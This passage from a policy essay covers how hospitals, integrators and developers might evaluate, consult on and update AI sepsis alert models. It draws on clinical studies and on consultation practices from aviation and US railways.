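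These invented figures are close to those of a real product. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. Epic, which sells hospital records software, had built the model and recommended a threshold for hospitals' first evaluation. At that threshold, 14.5% of the stays the model flagged involved sepsis, compared with about 15% of the alerts in the example.

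The result depended heavily on how Tuttle and colleagues counted. When they assessed the model's predictions hour by hour instead of once per hospital stay, only about 4% of the positive ones were right. The hourly figure may be closer to the experience of nurses who receive repeated alerts. Hospitals often mute repeats for a while, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model became barely better than chance at telling which patients would develop sepsis. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later correct ones. A hospital could therefore spoil an integrator's product by choosing a setting that looks sensible, so it should consult the integrator first.

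A higher threshold does not always solve the problem either. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that no more than half of an updated sepsis model's positive results were correct, even at thresholds that few patients reached. Hospitals may also lack performance figures for the kinds of patients they treat. According to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, hundreds of hospitals have adopted Epic's deterioration index, but the company does not report its performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

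General-purpose models may reduce false alarms. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes adding an open language model to a sepsis alert in two emergency departments in San Diego. When the original model was uncertain, the language model searched the patient's notes for signs of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it. The share of alerts that were right rose from 25% to 58%, while the system still detected about 71% of cases. In a 20-bed unit, this would mean about four false alarms a day instead of 16. The team tested its own system on 754 visits over six weeks, and other hospitals might not do as well.

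A hospital can gather much of the evidence it needs in a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions but staff do not see them. In the example, a two-week trial would include about 280 deteriorating patients, enough to estimate the detection rate to within roughly four percentage points, and would also show the daily number of alerts. Since a silent trial cannot show how nurses respond, the hospital should then run a short live trial on one ward before releasing the alert everywhere.

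The nurses then have 14 days to answer. The hospital should ask them who will receive each alert, what that person will stop doing to respond, and what will happen when there are more than the 60 alerts they have the staff to answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review, finds that the research deals inconsistently with who gets an alert and whether the workload is manageable. Ontario's experience with surgical checklists is a reason to have the nurses answer in their own words instead of ticking boxes. If the safety officer overrules the nurses, the officer must explain in writing how the hospital will answer 115 alerts with enough staff for 60.

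### Reports from end users

Once the alert is in use, a hospital could send its integrator more reports than the integrator can read. Airlines for America's standard addresses the same problem in aviation by having each airline screen reports first. A mechanic who has trouble following an instruction tells the airline, which decides whether the problem affects safety and whether to correct it internally or report it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer should reply as quickly as possible, and the airline should tell the mechanic what came of the report.

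The kind of reply can also depend on the problem. Guidance on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, suggests that manufacturers correct a simple error, such as a wrong number in a manual, through their usual messaging system. More complex changes may need testing, and widespread problems may need face-to-face meetings. For the hospital alert, a message would be enough to correct a mislabelled button, but the integrator should visit if nurses on several wards had begun to ignore the alert.

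Screening has a serious weakness, because a report that seems trivial at one site may be part of a pattern. If 40 hospitals each dismissed one odd result a year, none would know about the other 39. Each hospital should therefore send the integrator a monthly count of the reports it screened out, sorted by type. When the integrator confirms a danger, it should warn every hospital that uses the product.

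Developers can also send users too many warnings. The *Airworthiness Directives Process Review* (2009), written by FAA and industry specialists on the AD Compliance Review Team, counted about 250 binding directives a year for US aviation. An audit of 5,628 cases found that airlines had complied in 98% of them, so a limited number of binding warnings seems manageable. The team still thought that manufacturers' instructions should begin by explaining their safety purpose. Such explanations could also help users of AI systems, since a nurse who knows why a setting matters is more likely to notice when it no longer fits.

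### Changes to a model already in service

After a hospital approves an alert built on a model, the developer can replace that model overnight. In San Diego, the health system ran its own copy of the language model, so presumably nobody outside could change it without the health system's knowledge. A hospital lacks that protection if its alert calls a model on the developer's computers.

A planned change could take up to 60 days. On the first day, the developer would send integrators the list of changes and its test results, and let them use the new version alongside the old one. By day 30, the integrators would have run the same past cases through both versions and sent their objections. The developer would use the remaining days to answer, make corrections and set a date for the change. It would keep the old version available until each operator with a gate had decided whether to accept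 the new one, subject to the one-year limit for retirement.

Each comparison should include the version the hospital last approved, not just the previous one. Suppose the hospital chose the higher threshold, with 58 alerts a day, and each of five updates then raises the false-alarm rate by 0.4 percentage points. Each update adds only about four alerts a day, but together they bring the total to 78, well above the 60 that nurses can answer.

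Somebody also has to keep the safety case up to date. Loba and colleagues suggest that developers of automated vehicles start the safety argument early, revise it throughout design and then use data from the road to check that it remains valid. The hospital could similarly compare the number of alerts each week with the number in its safety case. MITRE also advises keeping the original development team involved after release. Otherwise, the people who understand a model best may have moved on to the next one.

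Delay is a strong objection to consultation before an update, because patients go without the better version in the meantime. Suppose an update would detect one more deteriorating patient a day, but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would miss seven more a day for 60 days before anyone noticed. Waiting 30 days would mean missing an average of 27 patients whom the update would have detected. Releasing it immediately would mean missing an average of 42 because of the possible fault. Consultation would therefore have to catch about two-thirds of such faults to justify a 30-day wait, but only 15% to justify a week.

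A fault that large would show up quickly in a silent comparison. In a week, the hospital would have about 140 deteriorating patients. The old version would detect 98 of them and the faulty version 49. The 30 days should therefore be a maximum, and the change should go ahead as soon as everyone has tested it and answered. Faults that are smaller or affect only a few patients would take longer to find.

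Some changes, like the Airbus A320 repair, cannot wait even a week. For an urgent safety fix, the developer should notify everyone, make the change and consult afterwards. The US passenger railway rules also provide separately for safety-critical amendments that a railway cannot file 60 days ahead. A regulator could discourage developers from calling every update urgent by publishing how often each developer uses the exception and reviewing a sample of those cases.

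### One developer, 50 integrators and 2,000 operators

Suppose a developer has 50 integrators, each with 40 hospital customers. If it calls each party four times a year, as in the earlier estimate, and puts two employees on each hour-long call, consulting the integrators would take 400 staff hours a year. Consulting all 2,000 hospitals would take 16,000 hours, or about nine full-time jobs.

The hospitals would have much more work to do. If each spent 20 hours on every change, together they would spend 160,000 hours a year, equivalent to about 90 full-time jobs. Much of this work would be repeated, since 40 hospitals have the same product. The developer would also receive many comments about thresholds and screens that it did not design and could not change.

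Consultation in tiers would suit these relationships better. The developer would consult the 50 integrators, and each integrator would consult eight hospitals that represent its customers. This would involve 400 hospitals and cut the total time hospitals spend on consultation by four-fifths. To fit both tiers into 30 days, the hospitals could answer by day 20 and the integrators by day 30. An integrator might leave out a complaint that made its own product look bad, so it should attach the hospitals' unedited answers to its own.

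Aviation has tried a similar arrangement, the Lead Airline Process, in which a few airlines comment on a manufacturer's repair instructions on behalf of the others. The AD Compliance Review Team found that problems with coordination and resources often kept the parties from starting the process. The team was reviewing events in 2008, when airlines cancelled about 3,450 flights over suspected failures to comply with a directive on wiring. One cause was unclear instructions from the manufacturer, which better consultation might have exposed. Poor workmanship and conflicting interpretations also contributed.

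The FAA later described an updated process in which a lead airline can comment on instructions before the manufacturer publishes them. According to the FAA, the revised standard has the manufacturer and the lead airline decide together whether to involve the trade association, which should take part if a problem affects several fleets or could be very disruptive. The standard remains voluntary. A mandatory version for AI would need a named person responsible for starting each consultation, because the airlines' process often failed at that step.

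Representatives can also miss unusual conditions. Suppose a change is dangerous only for the 20 out of 2,000 hospitals that still use a certain old monitor. One national group of eight hospitals, chosen at random, would have about an 8% chance of including at least one of them. Fifty such groups, 400 hospitals in all, would have about a 99% chance if the old monitors were spread evenly among the integrators' customers. Many small groups are much safer than one. Hospitals outside the groups should still get the notice and have the right to object, because the groups will sometimes miss a problem that only one hospital has.

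The US passenger railway rules have a similar balance. A railway that consults a union has also consulted the employees the union represents. Employees of contractors that run significant parts of the railway's operations also count as affected. The Federal Railroad Administration (2022), which regulates the railways, makes clear that the duty to consult applies whether or not employees have a union. Small clinics without a user group should have the same protection.

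User groups need money as well as rights. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, held four workshops in Montreal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. One participant said monthly meetings could continue only if the budget paid for community members' childcare and travel. Hospitals would need staff to cover for the nurses who attend. A small fee on each product sold could pay for this, and would prevent the largest hospitals from filling every group because they can spare the staff. Mushkani and colleagues also propose that affected communities should be able to veto a system. User groups have no general veto in the arrangement here, because eight hospitals should not be able to deny a useful product to the other 32. Each hospital can still refuse to use the product.
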